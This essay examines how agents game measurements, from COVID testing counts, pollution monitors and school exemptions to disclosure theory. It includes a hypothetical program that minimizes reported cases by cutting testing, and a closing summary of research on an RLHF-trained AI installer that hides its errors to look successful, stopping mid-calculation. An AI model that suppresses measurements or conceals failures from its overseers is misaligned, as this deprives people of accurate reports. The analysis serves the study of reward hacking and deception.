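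The result depends on the ranges, for which there was little evidence so early in the pandemic. The 95% interval runs from 2.2 million to 14.9 million infections, or 3 to 20 times the confirmed cases. Even at the low end, two out of three infections went uncounted. The ratio of infections to confirmed cases also varied between states, from 5 to 33, so ranking states by confirmed cases was unreliable. In late June, Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also estimated that there were about ten unreported infections for every reported case.

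In Osaka, Zhang and Nishiura estimated infections from surveys of antibodies that infection produces but the mRNA vaccines do not. Dividing their estimates by the confirmed cases gives the number of infections per confirmed case:

| Wave | Ages 20–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2020 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| June–October 2020 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 13.5 |
| October 2020–February 2021 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
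| March–June 2021 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| June–December 2021 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Zhang and Nishiura point to limited PCR capacity in the first two waves. Between the second wave and the fourth, confirmed cases among people over 60 rose from 1,861 to 12,851, almost sevenfold. Estimated infections in that group fell from about 25,000 to 22,000. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so infections may have risen, perhaps as much as fourfold, but most of the remaining increase in cases would still have come from detection.

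Some of the estimates are weak. The interval for older people in the first wave runs from 495 to 12,232 infections, so the ratio of 1.0 in the table means little. Zhang and Nishiura report that detection got much worse in the sixth wave, when the Omicron variant spread, but their tables list fewer infections than confirmed cases for that wave (9,501 against 13,776 among older people). The published totals therefore do not support the claim, although the mismatch may be because they cut off part of the data for this wave.

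Japan's airport testing provides another measure of the gap, because it covered all arriving passengers, whether or not they felt ill. *Evaluating the Ascertainment Bias of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu, Anzai and Nishiura, 2026) compared the results for foreign passengers from 25 countries with the infection levels implied by those countries' own case counts, from October 2020 to July 2021. Passengers from high-income countries tested positive 1.76 times as often as the counts implied. The ratio was 25.7 for upper-middle-income countries and 24.4 for lower-middle-income ones. Anyone comparing official case counts between a rich country and a middle-income one would therefore have underestimated the middle-income country's relative burden by a factor of about 14.

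This calculation treats travelers as a random sample of their country's population, which they were not. Sick people cancel trips, and Japan required foreign visitors to show a recent negative test before departure, so the true gap may be larger. But people who travel during a pandemic may take more risks than their neighbors, which would make the true gap smaller. These differences seem unlikely to explain most of a 14-fold contrast.

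### Why the share of positive tests is ambiguous

One remedy is to divide confirmed cases by the number of tests, which gives the *positivity* rate. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* applies this idea to growth estimates by subtracting the growth rate of testing from the growth rate of cases. The correction works if the additional tests go to people who are as likely to be infected as those tested before, but they usually go to people who are less likely to be infected.

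In a hypothetical city of one million people, 10,000 are infected at any time. In the first week, laboratories test 5,000 people with symptoms and find 1,000 infections, a positivity of 20%. In the second week, they test 5,000 similar people, again finding 1,000 infections, and also screen 10,000 office workers regardless of symptoms. The workers have the same 1% infection rate as the city, which adds 100 positives. Positivity is now 1,100 out of 15,000, or 7.3%. The number of infected people has not changed, but confirmed cases have risen by 10% and positivity has fallen by almost two-thirds. An analyst who divided cases by tests would report a steep decline in infections.

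Positivity can also rise without more infections if a shortage forces doctors to reserve tests for the sickest patients. US positivity rose gradually from mid-March 2020. Pitzer and colleagues suggest that either authorities were detecting a larger share of infections, or states had reached their testing capacity and were prioritizing people who were more likely to be infected. In the first case, estimates of R would be too high. Positivity can also stay flat while an outbreak grows rapidly, as it did in their simulations when testing expanded in step with infections. The denominator can be unreliable too. California's reported number of negative tests jumped more than eightfold on March 13, without a matching increase in confirmed cases.

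Even when everyone at a site is tested, the positivity rate depends on who arrives there. On December 28, 2020, Japan stopped admitting new foreign visitors but continued to let foreign residents return. Positivity at its airports then declined for passengers from high-income and upper-middle-income countries, although reported infections in those countries leveled off or kept rising. Liu and colleagues associate the ban with a 78% reduction in positivity for the upper-middle-income group. Someone using airport positivity to monitor epidemics abroad would have seen an apparent improvement that was largely due to the change in who was traveling.

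Asahi, Undurraga and Wagner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA*, measured how confirmed cases varied with testing. From week to week in 2020, a 10% increase in a country's tests was associated with 5% to 6% more confirmed cases, which is consistent with additional tests finding fewer infections. From month to month, however, the same increase was associated with about 13% more cases, probably because growing outbreaks sent more people to get tested rather than because extra tests became that productive. These figures therefore do not isolate the effect of testing.

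Positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is most informative when it moves opposite to what a change in testing would produce. Niedzwiedz, O'Donnell and colleagues (2020), in *Ethnic and socioeconomic differences in SARS-CoV-2 infection*, studied 392,116 people in England, only 2,658 of whom had been tested. Black participants were 3.35 times as likely as white British ones to have a confirmed infection. Among those tested, Black participants were also 49% more likely to be positive, whereas their positivity should have been lower if doctors had simply tested them more readily. Cases recorded in hospitals, which depend less on how readily people get tested, showed a similar pattern.

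### Judging a policy by its case counts

Many public health measures change both transmission and testing. Suppose a city opens free testing sites and asks everyone who tests positive to isolate. Infections fall by 10% because infected people stay at home, and the share of infections detected rises by half. Confirmed cases then rise by 35%, so a successful program looks like a failure. An official judged on confirmed cases would have a reason to close the sites.

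The same confusion can make a useless measure look effective. Suppose infections grow by 10% a day throughout a month, and q, the share of infections recorded as cases, also grows by 10% a day while new laboratories open. The laboratories reach full capacity, and q stops growing, on the day the government orders people to stay at home. Case growth then drops from 21% a day to 10%, even if nobody obeys the order.

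US data from spring 2020 show how hard it is to rule out this confound. Pitzer and colleagues estimated R from case counts and found that it generally started above 4, then fell below 2 nationally by March 24. In some states it had declined substantially before the governor issued a stay-at-home order. They suggest that the high early values may reflect how few cases were detected at the start. Someone who simply compared the weeks before and after an order would credit the order with a decline that had already begun, and part of that decline may not have been real. People may also have started avoiding one another before they were told to, and case counts alone are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the decline.

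Hospital admissions and deaths depend less than case counts do on how many people get tested, so they are a useful second measure. Gostic and colleagues point out that these measures are distorted too. A full hospital admits fewer patients, and an outbreak among young people causes few admissions. Random population surveys don't depend on who seeks a test, so analysts can use them to calibrate case counts.

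### Trump's claims about testing in June 2020

On June 15, 2020, President Donald Trump said at a public meeting, "If we stopped testing right now, we'd have very few cases, if any," according to the transcript published by the White House. Five days later, he told a rally in Tulsa that widespread testing finds more cases, and said, "So I said to my people slow the testing down, please." A White House official said that he was joking, according to Reuters' *Trump urges slowdown in COVID-19 testing, calling it a 'double-edge sword'* (2020). The Associated Press reported that Trump then said, "I don't kid." Four senior health officials, including Redfield and Anthony Fauci, told Congress that they had received no instruction to slow testing.

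Trump was right that less testing would produce a lower count. The infections would still occur, and there would probably be more of them, because people who don't know they are infected are less likely to isolate, as CNN's *More testing isn't the reason US coronavirus case numbers are getting worse* (2020) pointed out. The administration also made the stronger claim that testing explained the rise in cases. At the June 15 meeting, Vice President Mike Pence attributed the "vast majority" of new cases to increased testing.

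The claim had some support at that point. Pence said that positivity and hospitalizations were flat in California. *COVID-TRACK* found that testing there had grown as fast as cases or slightly faster, so more testing might explain much of the increase. But Pence acknowledged that positivity was rising in a few states, including Arizona and Texas. A day later, *White House steps up effort to downplay coronavirus concerns* (Madhani and Stobbe, 2020) reported that hospitalization rates were increasing in 11 states.

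Over the following weeks the claim became much harder to defend. The US reported about 21,000 cases a day in early June and more than 66,000 by late July, according to a New York Times analysis summarized by KFF Health News. If positivity had stayed at its early June level of 4.8%, the additional tests would have brought the daily count to only about 38,000. Tests had therefore grown by a factor of 1.8 and positivity by a factor of 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, testing accounts for 52% of the growth in cases:

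ln(38 / 21) / ln(66 / 21) ≈ 0.59 / 1.15 ≈ 0.52

This estimate is generous because it assumes that the extra tests found infections at the same rate as the earlier ones. If instead 10% more tests yield 5% to 6% more cases, as in the weekly figures from Asahi and colleagues, testing accounts for between a quarter and a third of the growth. Even that share may be too high, since the outbreak itself led to some of the extra testing. Hans-Georg Kräusslich, an infectious disease specialist in Heidelberg, told CNN that "more symptomatic infections 'create' more testing."

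The trend in test positivity also counts against the claim. PolitiFact noted that positivity peaked above 20% in early April and then fell as testing expanded. This is what happens when tests reach people at lower risk. From June, positivity rose while testing continued to expand. In the month to July 9, it went from 6.6% to 15.6% in Texas, from 12.7% to 26.8% in Arizona and from 4.1% to 19.1% in Florida. For testing alone to produce this rise, states would have had to become much better at choosing infected people to test while testing many more people.

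Hospital admissions offered a check that didn't depend on the number of tests. Ornstein and Ngu (2020), in *Despite Trump, Testing Is Not Causing Case Counts to Rise*, wrote that falling admissions would support the administration's explanation that cases were rising because of testing, while rising admissions would contradict it. In Miami-Dade County, where 26% of tests were positive in early July, the mayor said that hospitalizations were also rising and concluded that infections had increased. Hospital figures like these confirm that the outbreak was growing, but they don't show how much of the rise in cases came from testing.

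The effect of testing on case counts also differed by state. STAT's *Trump said Covid-19 testing 'creates more cases.' We did the math* (2020) compared May with July and found 26 states where more testing coincided with a real increase in prevalence, and seven where testing explained the rise in cases. In Florida, cases grew sevenfold in a month while tests only doubled. ProPublica reported that New York was testing about 50% more in June than in late May, and that only about 1% of its tests were positive. Its case count still fell.

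Trump also argued that the US had more cases than other countries because it tested more. By July 8, the US had about 15 times as many confirmed cases as Germany, with only four times the population. It also had about 15 times as many deaths, and death counts depend much less on how many people with mild symptoms get tested.

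## Why an optimizer looks less, or more, than it should

Suppose a city lets a computer program control its testing for an infectious disease, and judges the program by how few cases are reported. The program chooses what share of infected people the city tests and isolates. More testing improves public health because isolation prevents further infections, but it also means that a larger share of infections are reported, as happened with COVID-19. Whether the program tests too little depends partly on which effect changes the number of reported cases more.

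### A controller that sets its own testing

Say that 10,000 people would catch the disease without any testing, and that testing and isolating every infected person would prevent a share b of those infections. Then

True infections = 10,000 × (1 − bx)

Reported cases = 10,000 × x × (1 − bx)

The second formula is M = Nθq again, with x as the ascertainment probability, except that the true rate now falls as x rises. If b is 0.8, the results are:

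| Share tested and isolated (x) | True infections | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7,600 | 2,280 |
| 0.625 | 5,000 | 3,125 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A program that minimizes reported cases will choose x = 0. It gets a perfect score, and the city gets five times as many infections as it would with full testing. (This assumes that officials take the reports at face value and don't become suspicious when they stop.)

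Reported cases rise until x reaches 0.625 and then fall. When x is low, 10% more testing finds nearly 10% more cases, because it prevents few infections. The two effects balance when bx is one half, meaning testing has prevented half of the infections. If b is below 0.5, even full testing prevents less than half, so reported cases keep rising as x increases and the lowest x the city allows always scores best.

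The city could require the program to test at least a certain share. With a minimum of 0.3, the lowest allowed level of testing gives 2,280 reported cases and full testing gives 2,000, so full testing now has the best score. With a minimum of 0.25, both give 2,000. In general, this break-even minimum is (1 − b)/b, so the city needs a higher minimum when testing prevents fewer infections. For b = 0.6, it is 0.67.

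A program may still fail to find the best score, because many learning methods make small changes and keep those that improve it. At x = 0.5 the city reports 3,000 cases. Raising x to 0.55 increases reported cases to 3,080, and lowering x to 0.45 reduces them to 2,880, so the program tests less. It continues down to the minimum of 0.3 and stays there, with 7,600 people infected. A program that starts at 0.7 goes up to full testing instead. If the starting point is random between 0.3 and 1, the program has a 46% chance of starting below 0.625 and ending at the minimum. The city can avoid this by setting the minimum above 0.625, or by using a learning method that tries very different levels of testing before settling on one.

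Testing also costs money. Suppose the cost is proportional to x, and the program's score counts the cost of full testing as c additional cases. With a minimum of 0.3, a program judged on reported cases prefers full testing only if c is below 400. If the city could judge the program on true infections, the program would prefer full testing for any c up to 8,000. A program judged on reported cases therefore gives up full testing at one-twentieth of the cost that would justify giving it up.

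Reported cases fall as soon as the city cuts testing, but the additional infections take time to appear. Suppose the city is testing everyone and has 2,000 infections when the program halves testing. In the first week infections stay at about 2,000, so reported cases drop to about 1,000. Eventually infections climb to 6,000 and reported cases to 3,000. A program judged mainly on next week's figures would make this cut even though full testing gives a better score in the long run.

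A program scored on reported cases may therefore choose too little testing, depending on how strongly testing reduces infections, what range of testing the city allows, and how the program learns, including how far ahead it looks.

### What published epidemic controllers optimize

Researchers have trained many programs to control epidemics, nearly all of them in simulations. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 such studies. A simulator records every infection, including those no doctor would have found, so researchers can reward a program for reducing the true number.

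Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to decide each week which of 640 districts in a simulated India to lock down. Its reward falls with every simulated infection, death and day of lockdown. Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020), in *EpidemiOptim*, trained controllers to turn a lockdown in the Paris region on or off each week, with penalties for deaths and lost economic output. Their simulator distinguishes detected infections from undetected ones, but it calculates deaths as a fixed 0.5% of the people who are no longer infected. Neither controller can change how much testing takes place, and testing less would not improve its score even if it could.

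In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control*, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) base a controller's reward on the reported number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care and the cost of restrictions. They chose the intensive care figure because many countries publish it consistently, whereas data from population testing are often missing or unreliable early in an epidemic. The controller sets one of four levels of restrictions every ten days. It cannot influence testing or decide which patients get an intensive care bed, so it cannot improve its score by turning patients away.

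One study in the survey by Liu, Liu and Liu penalizes both confirmed cases and deaths, but its controller only opens and closes transport links between cities. If such a controller also set the amount of testing, the penalty for deaths would protect against too little testing only if it were large enough. In the city example, suppose one infected person in 200 dies and the city records every death. Full testing then scores better than no testing if a death counts for more than 50 reported cases. For a program that starts with no testing and learns in small steps, a death has to count for more than 250 reported cases.

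A few controllers do choose how much to test. The survey describes one that sets rates of HIV diagnosis, one that sets the size of the area to screen for COVID-19, and one that can select a package of testing, contact tracing and quarantine. In *Epidemic Decision-making System Based Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023), the controllers choose from seven measures, including testing people and isolating those who are positive. The health part of the reward rises as new infections fall, and it counts all new infections, whether or not testing identifies them, so testing less does not improve this part of the reward.

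But the health part of the score drops to zero if deaths exceed a limit, and the simulator calculates deaths only among identified carriers. Suppose 10,000 people become infected and 1% of identified carriers die. If testing identifies half of the infected, 50 people die, and if it identifies a tenth, 10 die. With a limit of 40 deaths, testing less keeps the health part from dropping to zero. Unidentified carriers never die in this simulation, so testing less reduces the simulated deaths themselves, not just the recorded count. But unidentified carriers remain infectious, so testing less also leads to more infections later, which lowers the score. The formulas create a reason to test less in some situations, but they don't establish that a trained controller would do so.

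The problem would become more serious if governments let such programs learn from real epidemics, where nobody knows the true number of infections. Governments have rarely done this. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found no real lockdown or travel restriction that relied solely on reinforcement learning. It found one large system that governed real testing, at the Greek border, where the goal was to find more infections.

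### When the score counts finds

An agent rewarded for each problem it finds has a reason to look harder, but it may also have a reason to let problems continue. If the city reverses its score and rewards the program for every reported case, the program's best choice is x = 0.625, at which it finds 3,125 cases while 5,000 people become infected. Further testing would prevent so many infections that the program would find fewer cases. This reward leads to full testing only if b is 0.5 or less.

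Greece's system had less control over how many infections there were to find. In the summer of 2020, the country could test only about one in six arriving households. The government first planned to pick travelers at random, but instead deployed a reinforcement learning system called Eva, which chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from August to the end of October. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Each household submitted a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped travelers by country, region, age and gender, and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group.

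Eva ranked groups by a risk score that combined the estimated infection rate with the uncertainty about it. A group with an estimated rate of 0.2% and few recent tests might rank above one with a well-established rate of 0.3%. Some tests therefore went to groups that were probably not the most infected, which kept the estimates current. In reinforcement learning this is known as *exploration*. If Eva had tested only the groups with the highest estimated rates, after a few days it would have had no recent results for the others and would have missed a sudden outbreak in one of them, a problem Bastani and colleagues call a "blind spot."

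To estimate how many infections random testing would have found, Bastani and colleagues reweighted Eva's results. If Eva tested 40% of a group and random testing would have covered 20%, each infection Eva found in that group counts as half. In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October fewer people arrived, and Eva could test about 31% of them. Its advantage shrank to 1.36 times, as one would expect, because the choice of whom to test matters less when a larger share of arrivals is tested.

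Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with policies that target travelers based on their home country's official figures. In the peak season, Eva found 1.45 times as many infections as a policy using cases per capita, and 1.25 times as many as one using the share of positive tests. The official figures were almost useless for identifying the countries whose travelers were most often infected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models that used them scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised the score to 0.62.

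These comparisons come from Eva's designers. A *Review and Commentary* (2021) by a data science group at the University of Piraeus argues that flaws and biases in the methods leave the claims unjustified. The exact multiples may well be wrong, but some advantage over random testing is plausible, since infection rates differed between groups and even rough estimates of those rates would help.

The government set the testing budget at each port, so Eva could not reduce testing. Officials also had the final say over which countries' travelers had to show a negative test before coming. This requirement cut travel from a country by about 39%. According to Bastani and colleagues, imposing it early, on Eva's advice, kept out a number of infected travelers equal to 6.7% of those Eva caught in the peak season. A program that controlled this rule and was rewarded only for finding infections would have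 had an incentive not to impose it, because each infected traveler who stayed home would be one fewer to find.

### Police who find crime where they look for it

Even when nobody rewards finds, looking can become lopsided if past finds determine where to look next. Some police departments use software that predicts crime from past records and sends officers to the places with the highest predictions. The crimes officers discover there then go into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this with a model of two neighborhoods and one officer.

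The model represents the records as an urn of red and black balls, one color for each neighborhood. Every day, the software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of that color. If crime is equally common in both places, the share of visits to each eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

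Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to the other. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give the second neighborhood 52% of them, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its share approaches 100%. Each discovered crime adds a ball to the urn, with no adjustment for the number of visits, so a neighborhood that gets more visits also gets more balls, and therefore even more visits.

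With such similar crime rates, this would take a very long time. The number of balls for the second neighborhood grows roughly as the number for the first raised to the power 1.1. An urn that starts with 100 balls for each neighborhood would need about 14,000 discovered crimes to move from an even split to 60:40. At one visit a day, that would take more than 300 years. For neighborhoods this similar, early luck is a bigger practical problem than the eventual limit.

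The loop works faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California. They set the starting balls from police records and the true crime rates from estimates of drug use, and removed 1% of the balls each day to imitate software that trains only on recent data. The first area should have received 56.7% of visits, in proportion to drug use, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved toward sending the officer there every time.

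Real systems also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer goes. If these get the same weight as discovered crimes, then by the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, about 60% of visits go to the first area, which is only slightly too many. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much occurs, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

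They also tested PredPol, a commercial program used by the Los Angeles police and others. In year-long simulations, its allocations varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. To correct this, they had the software discard a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more. If 90% of visits go to one neighborhood, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those in the other. With this change, PredPol's allocations fluctuated around the correct split. Eva avoided the same problem by estimating infections per test instead of counting them, and by continuing to test groups that seemed less infected.

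The policing results come from simulations in which an officer's presence doesn't deter crime. They show how the loop can arise, but not how much it distorted any actual city's patrols.

### Pollution monitors that stop before bad air

People with a stake in a measurement sometimes measure less when measuring would hurt them. The study of US air quality by Mu and colleagues began with a suspicious case. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. Around that time, a nearby fine-particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. A federal investigation blamed an equipment malfunction.

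Mu and colleagues compared this monitor's output around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014 with its output in the several weeks before and after each. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but that share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert. When the researchers replaced the alerts with 21 random dates and repeated the comparison 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the trials produced a change as large as the real one.

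A test of 1,359 monitors at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 68 by chance alone. It flagged clearly more, and the excess came from monitors that produced fewer readings around alerts rather than more. The flagged monitors were also strongly clustered by location. They made up 23 of the 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, but very few of the many monitors in Chicago and Philadelphia. This points to something about the local agencies, since random equipment failures would not cluster by city.

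A minimum number of readings does little to prevent this, because an agency can meet it and still skip the worst days. Suppose that fine particles average 12 micrograms per cubic meter on 80 days of a quarter and 45 on the other 10. The average is 15.7, above the annual limit of 15 that applied during the study. If the monitor misses the 10 bad days, the recorded average falls to 12, yet the monitor still has 89% of its readings, above the required 75%.

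Weather doesn't seem to explain the gaps on bad days, though storms or heat could both disrupt the equipment and raise pollution. When Mu and colleagues gave several machine learning models detailed weather data, none predicted missing readings better than assuming that no readings would be missing. Dirty air also probably didn't overwhelm the monitors, since approved fine-particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic meter and more than 99% of the daily readings were below 100. The remaining explanation is maintenance, which federal officials suggested and which would be well-intentioned.

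The pattern fits the agencies' incentives better. Monitors in counties that violated federal standards were 64% more likely to be flagged than others in the same state, and those counties face expensive requirements until their recorded air quality improves. Mu and colleagues also estimated pollution on the missing days, using nearby monitors and models based partly on satellite data. At flagged monitors, the missing days included more very polluted ones than the recorded days did. They found no such difference at the other monitors.

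This is strong evidence that the missing readings at some monitors were not a random sample. It is weaker evidence that anyone deliberately switched off a particular monitor, since counties that violate the standards may differ in other ways, such as how they schedule repairs.

### Students whom schools leave out

Schools can raise their average test score without teaching anyone more, by keeping weak students out of the average. If 80 students average 70 points and 20 average 40, the school's mean is 64. Exempting half of the weaker group raises it to 66.7. As with the pollution monitors, the distortion depends on which results are missing.

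Florida introduced a statewide test in 1996, and scores from students in certain special education categories did not count toward a school's total. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed individual students in six large counties and found that once testing began, schools became significantly more likely to classify poor students and students with low past scores as disabled. The increase was concentrated in low-income schools close to failing under the state's rules. Schools had reason to avoid a bad grade, which can make a district less attractive to families and lower house prices, as NBER's *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules* notes.

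A more charitable explanation is that the new test may have led to more diagnoses by helping teachers notice real learning difficulties. Schools close to failing might also have worked hardest to get struggling students extra help. Figlio and Getzler compared each student with themselves over time and adjusted for existing trends, so a general rise in diagnoses or a change in who attended the schools is unlikely to explain the result. Their comparison is less able to distinguish attempts to exclude students from sincere attempts to help them, because both would affect weak students at schools under pressure.

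A second test comes from Texas, whose rating system in the 1990s also let schools exempt some students. The incentive to do so varied across schools and groups of students. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback worked out where an exemption would help a school's rating most, then checked whether exemptions had increased there. They found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior." This design deals better with the charitable explanation, since a student's need for help shouldn't depend on how much an exemption would improve the school's rating. But some exemptions are fair to students who can't reasonably take the test, and a rule that counted everyone would penalize schools that teach many of them.

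### When the schedule is out of the agent's hands

An agent that cannot change when measurements are taken may change what happens at those times. For example, Zou found cleaner air on every sixth day, when many US particle monitors run. This is the reverse of the cases that Mu and colleagues studied, in which expected pollution changed the monitoring. Local governments probably contributed to the cleaner air, since those in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, for example by driving less.

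A six-day cycle in pollution is hard to explain innocently, because neither the weather nor the working week follows one. Zou found no such cycle around monitors that ran every day. The largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tended to occur in areas with many makers of wood products. That industry is polluting and often runs below full capacity, so its factories may find it easy to cut back for a day. The incentive would presumably have less effect where factories can't adjust so quickly.

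Daily monitoring would remove the unwatched days, but a 1993 federal estimate suggests it would raise the annual cost per site from about $21,000 to $41,000. It would not guarantee a complete record, because the monitors that Mu and colleagues flagged were already supposed to run every day.

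## When an evaluator can see through missing observations

US regulators could ask why a pollution monitor has no readings for some days and estimate the pollution on those days instead of ignoring them. If they knew that an agency tends to skip monitoring when pollution is high, they would treat a missing reading as evidence of bad air, and the agency might gain nothing by skipping those days. Whether an agent benefits from withholding observations therefore depends on how the evaluator interprets their absence.

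### Why silence can be bad news

Economists first worked this out for sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie about the number. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

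The same reasoning applies to the factory. Suppose a maintenance agent has inspected every machine and found between 0 and 100 faults, with each number equally likely. The agent can show the owner the inspection report or withhold it, but cannot alter it, and wants the owner to estimate as few faults as possible. If the owner assumes that a missing report means 50 faults, the average, every agent with fewer than 50 will show the report. The agents who withhold it then have 75 faults on average. Once the owner realizes this, agents with 50 to 75 faults also prefer to show their reports. The estimate for a missing report rises to 87.5, then to about 94, and so on, until only an agent with 100 faults has nothing to gain by reporting.

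Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer draws sensible conclusions from every possible report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism."

The argument needs strong assumptions. Reports have to be truthful, and the buyer has to notice when something is missing. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The buyer also needs time to take everything in. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. The buyer learns less but isn't deceived. An owner with time to read only five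 pages of a 50-page maintenance log is in a similar position.

Reporting also has to be free. Smith's lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, covers the case where it is costly. Suppose preparing a report costs the agent the equivalent of 10 extra faults in the owner's estimate. Agents with more than 80 faults then withhold their reports, and the owner correctly estimates that a missing report means 90 faults on average. An agent with exactly 80 is indifferent, because reporting is also equivalent to an estimate of 90. The owner's estimates are right on average whether or not anyone reports, so the agents as a group spend money on reports without improving their average standing. They would be better off if they could all commit in advance to report nothing.

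### When there may be nothing to disclose

Managers often keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why. In the one Smith presents, some managers have no information and can't prove it. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one of them.

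In the factory, suppose that the inspection system sometimes breaks down, so that no report exists, and that the owner can't distinguish a breakdown from a withheld report. Let u be the probability of a breakdown. Agents withhold their reports if they have more than T faults, and T is also the owner's estimate when a report is missing. For fault numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, Smith's condition for the threshold becomes

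u × (T − 50) = (1 − u) × (100 − T)² / 200

| Chance of a breakdown (u) | Owner's estimate when the report is missing (T) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 76 |
| 20% | 69 |
| 50% | 59 |

With u at 20%, about 200 of every 1,000 factories have no report because of a breakdown, and these average 50 faults. About 247 more withhold their reports because they have more than 69 faults, and these average about 85. Together, the factories without reports average 69 faults, so the owner's estimate is correct for the group. But a factory with 100 faults benefits from that estimate at the expense of factories whose inspection system really did break down.

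The owner could announce that every missing report will count as 100 faults. Agents would then stop withholding reports, but one in five would get a score twice as bad as their average condition, because of a breakdown they may not have caused. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* similarly calls full skepticism by buyers inappropriate when sellers may have no information.

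Pollution monitors sometimes break down, so a gap in the data on a high-pollution day can look like any other gap. An agent that can make breakdowns more common gains a better excuse for missing readings. An agency that forecasts pollution can withhold a reading without seeing it first.

According to Smith, this model suits cases such as drug trials, where investors don't know whether a company has results yet. It is less suitable when managers obviously have the information, such as when they black out details in a contract. In those cases, the cost of disclosure is a more likely explanation for withholding it. Neither the model nor the cost of disclosure explains why managers disclose bad news as often as they do. Smith suggests they may be protecting their reputations or trying to avoid lawsuits.

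### Training an AI system on how good its work looks

Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the better one, a program learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce what the program rates highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the people see only part of what the system did.

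In their model, s is the full history of a task, such as every command the system ran and its result. The *return*, G(s), is how good that history is by the person's own standards. The person sees only an observation, o, such as a log file, and forms a belief, B(s|o), which is the probability that the person gives to each history after seeing o. The person's estimate of how well the task went is the average return under this belief:

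estimate(o) = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

The person usually prefers the log with the higher estimate, but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the estimates are close. The probability of preferring o₁ to o₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × [estimate(o₁) − estimate(o₂)]))

where a larger β means more consistent choices.

The standard training method treats these choices as if the person had seen the full histories, so it gives each history the value that the person assigned to its log. Lang and colleagues call this value the *observed return*, G_obs(s). Two histories that produce the same log get the same observed return, even if one was a success and the other a disaster.

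The true value of a policy, J, is the average of G over the histories that the policy produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same histories. Lang and colleagues prove that training favors the policy with the highest apparent value, assuming that comparisons are unlimited and that each history always produces the same log. Unlike the factory owner who counts log entries, the person here tries to estimate what happened, but their belief stays fixed when training changes the policy.

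### An installer that can hide its errors

In one example, the system installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (software for running programs on graphics chips) with normal logging, or try to install CUDA while discarding any error messages. If the last option fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, just as if the system had stopped after the drivers.

The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The person dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts another r points. When the log shows only the drivers, the person assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the system having stopped. The person therefore values such a log at 1 − h(5 + r), and a log with a visible CUDA failure at 1 − 5 = −4.

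Hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails. It looks better than reporting them if 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the person is more than 83% sure that a failure occurred when the log shows no errors. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. If the person doesn't mind concealment (r = 0), hiding errors still benefits the agent even when the person is nearly certain of a failure.

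If the installation works half the time and r = 1, the policies have these values:

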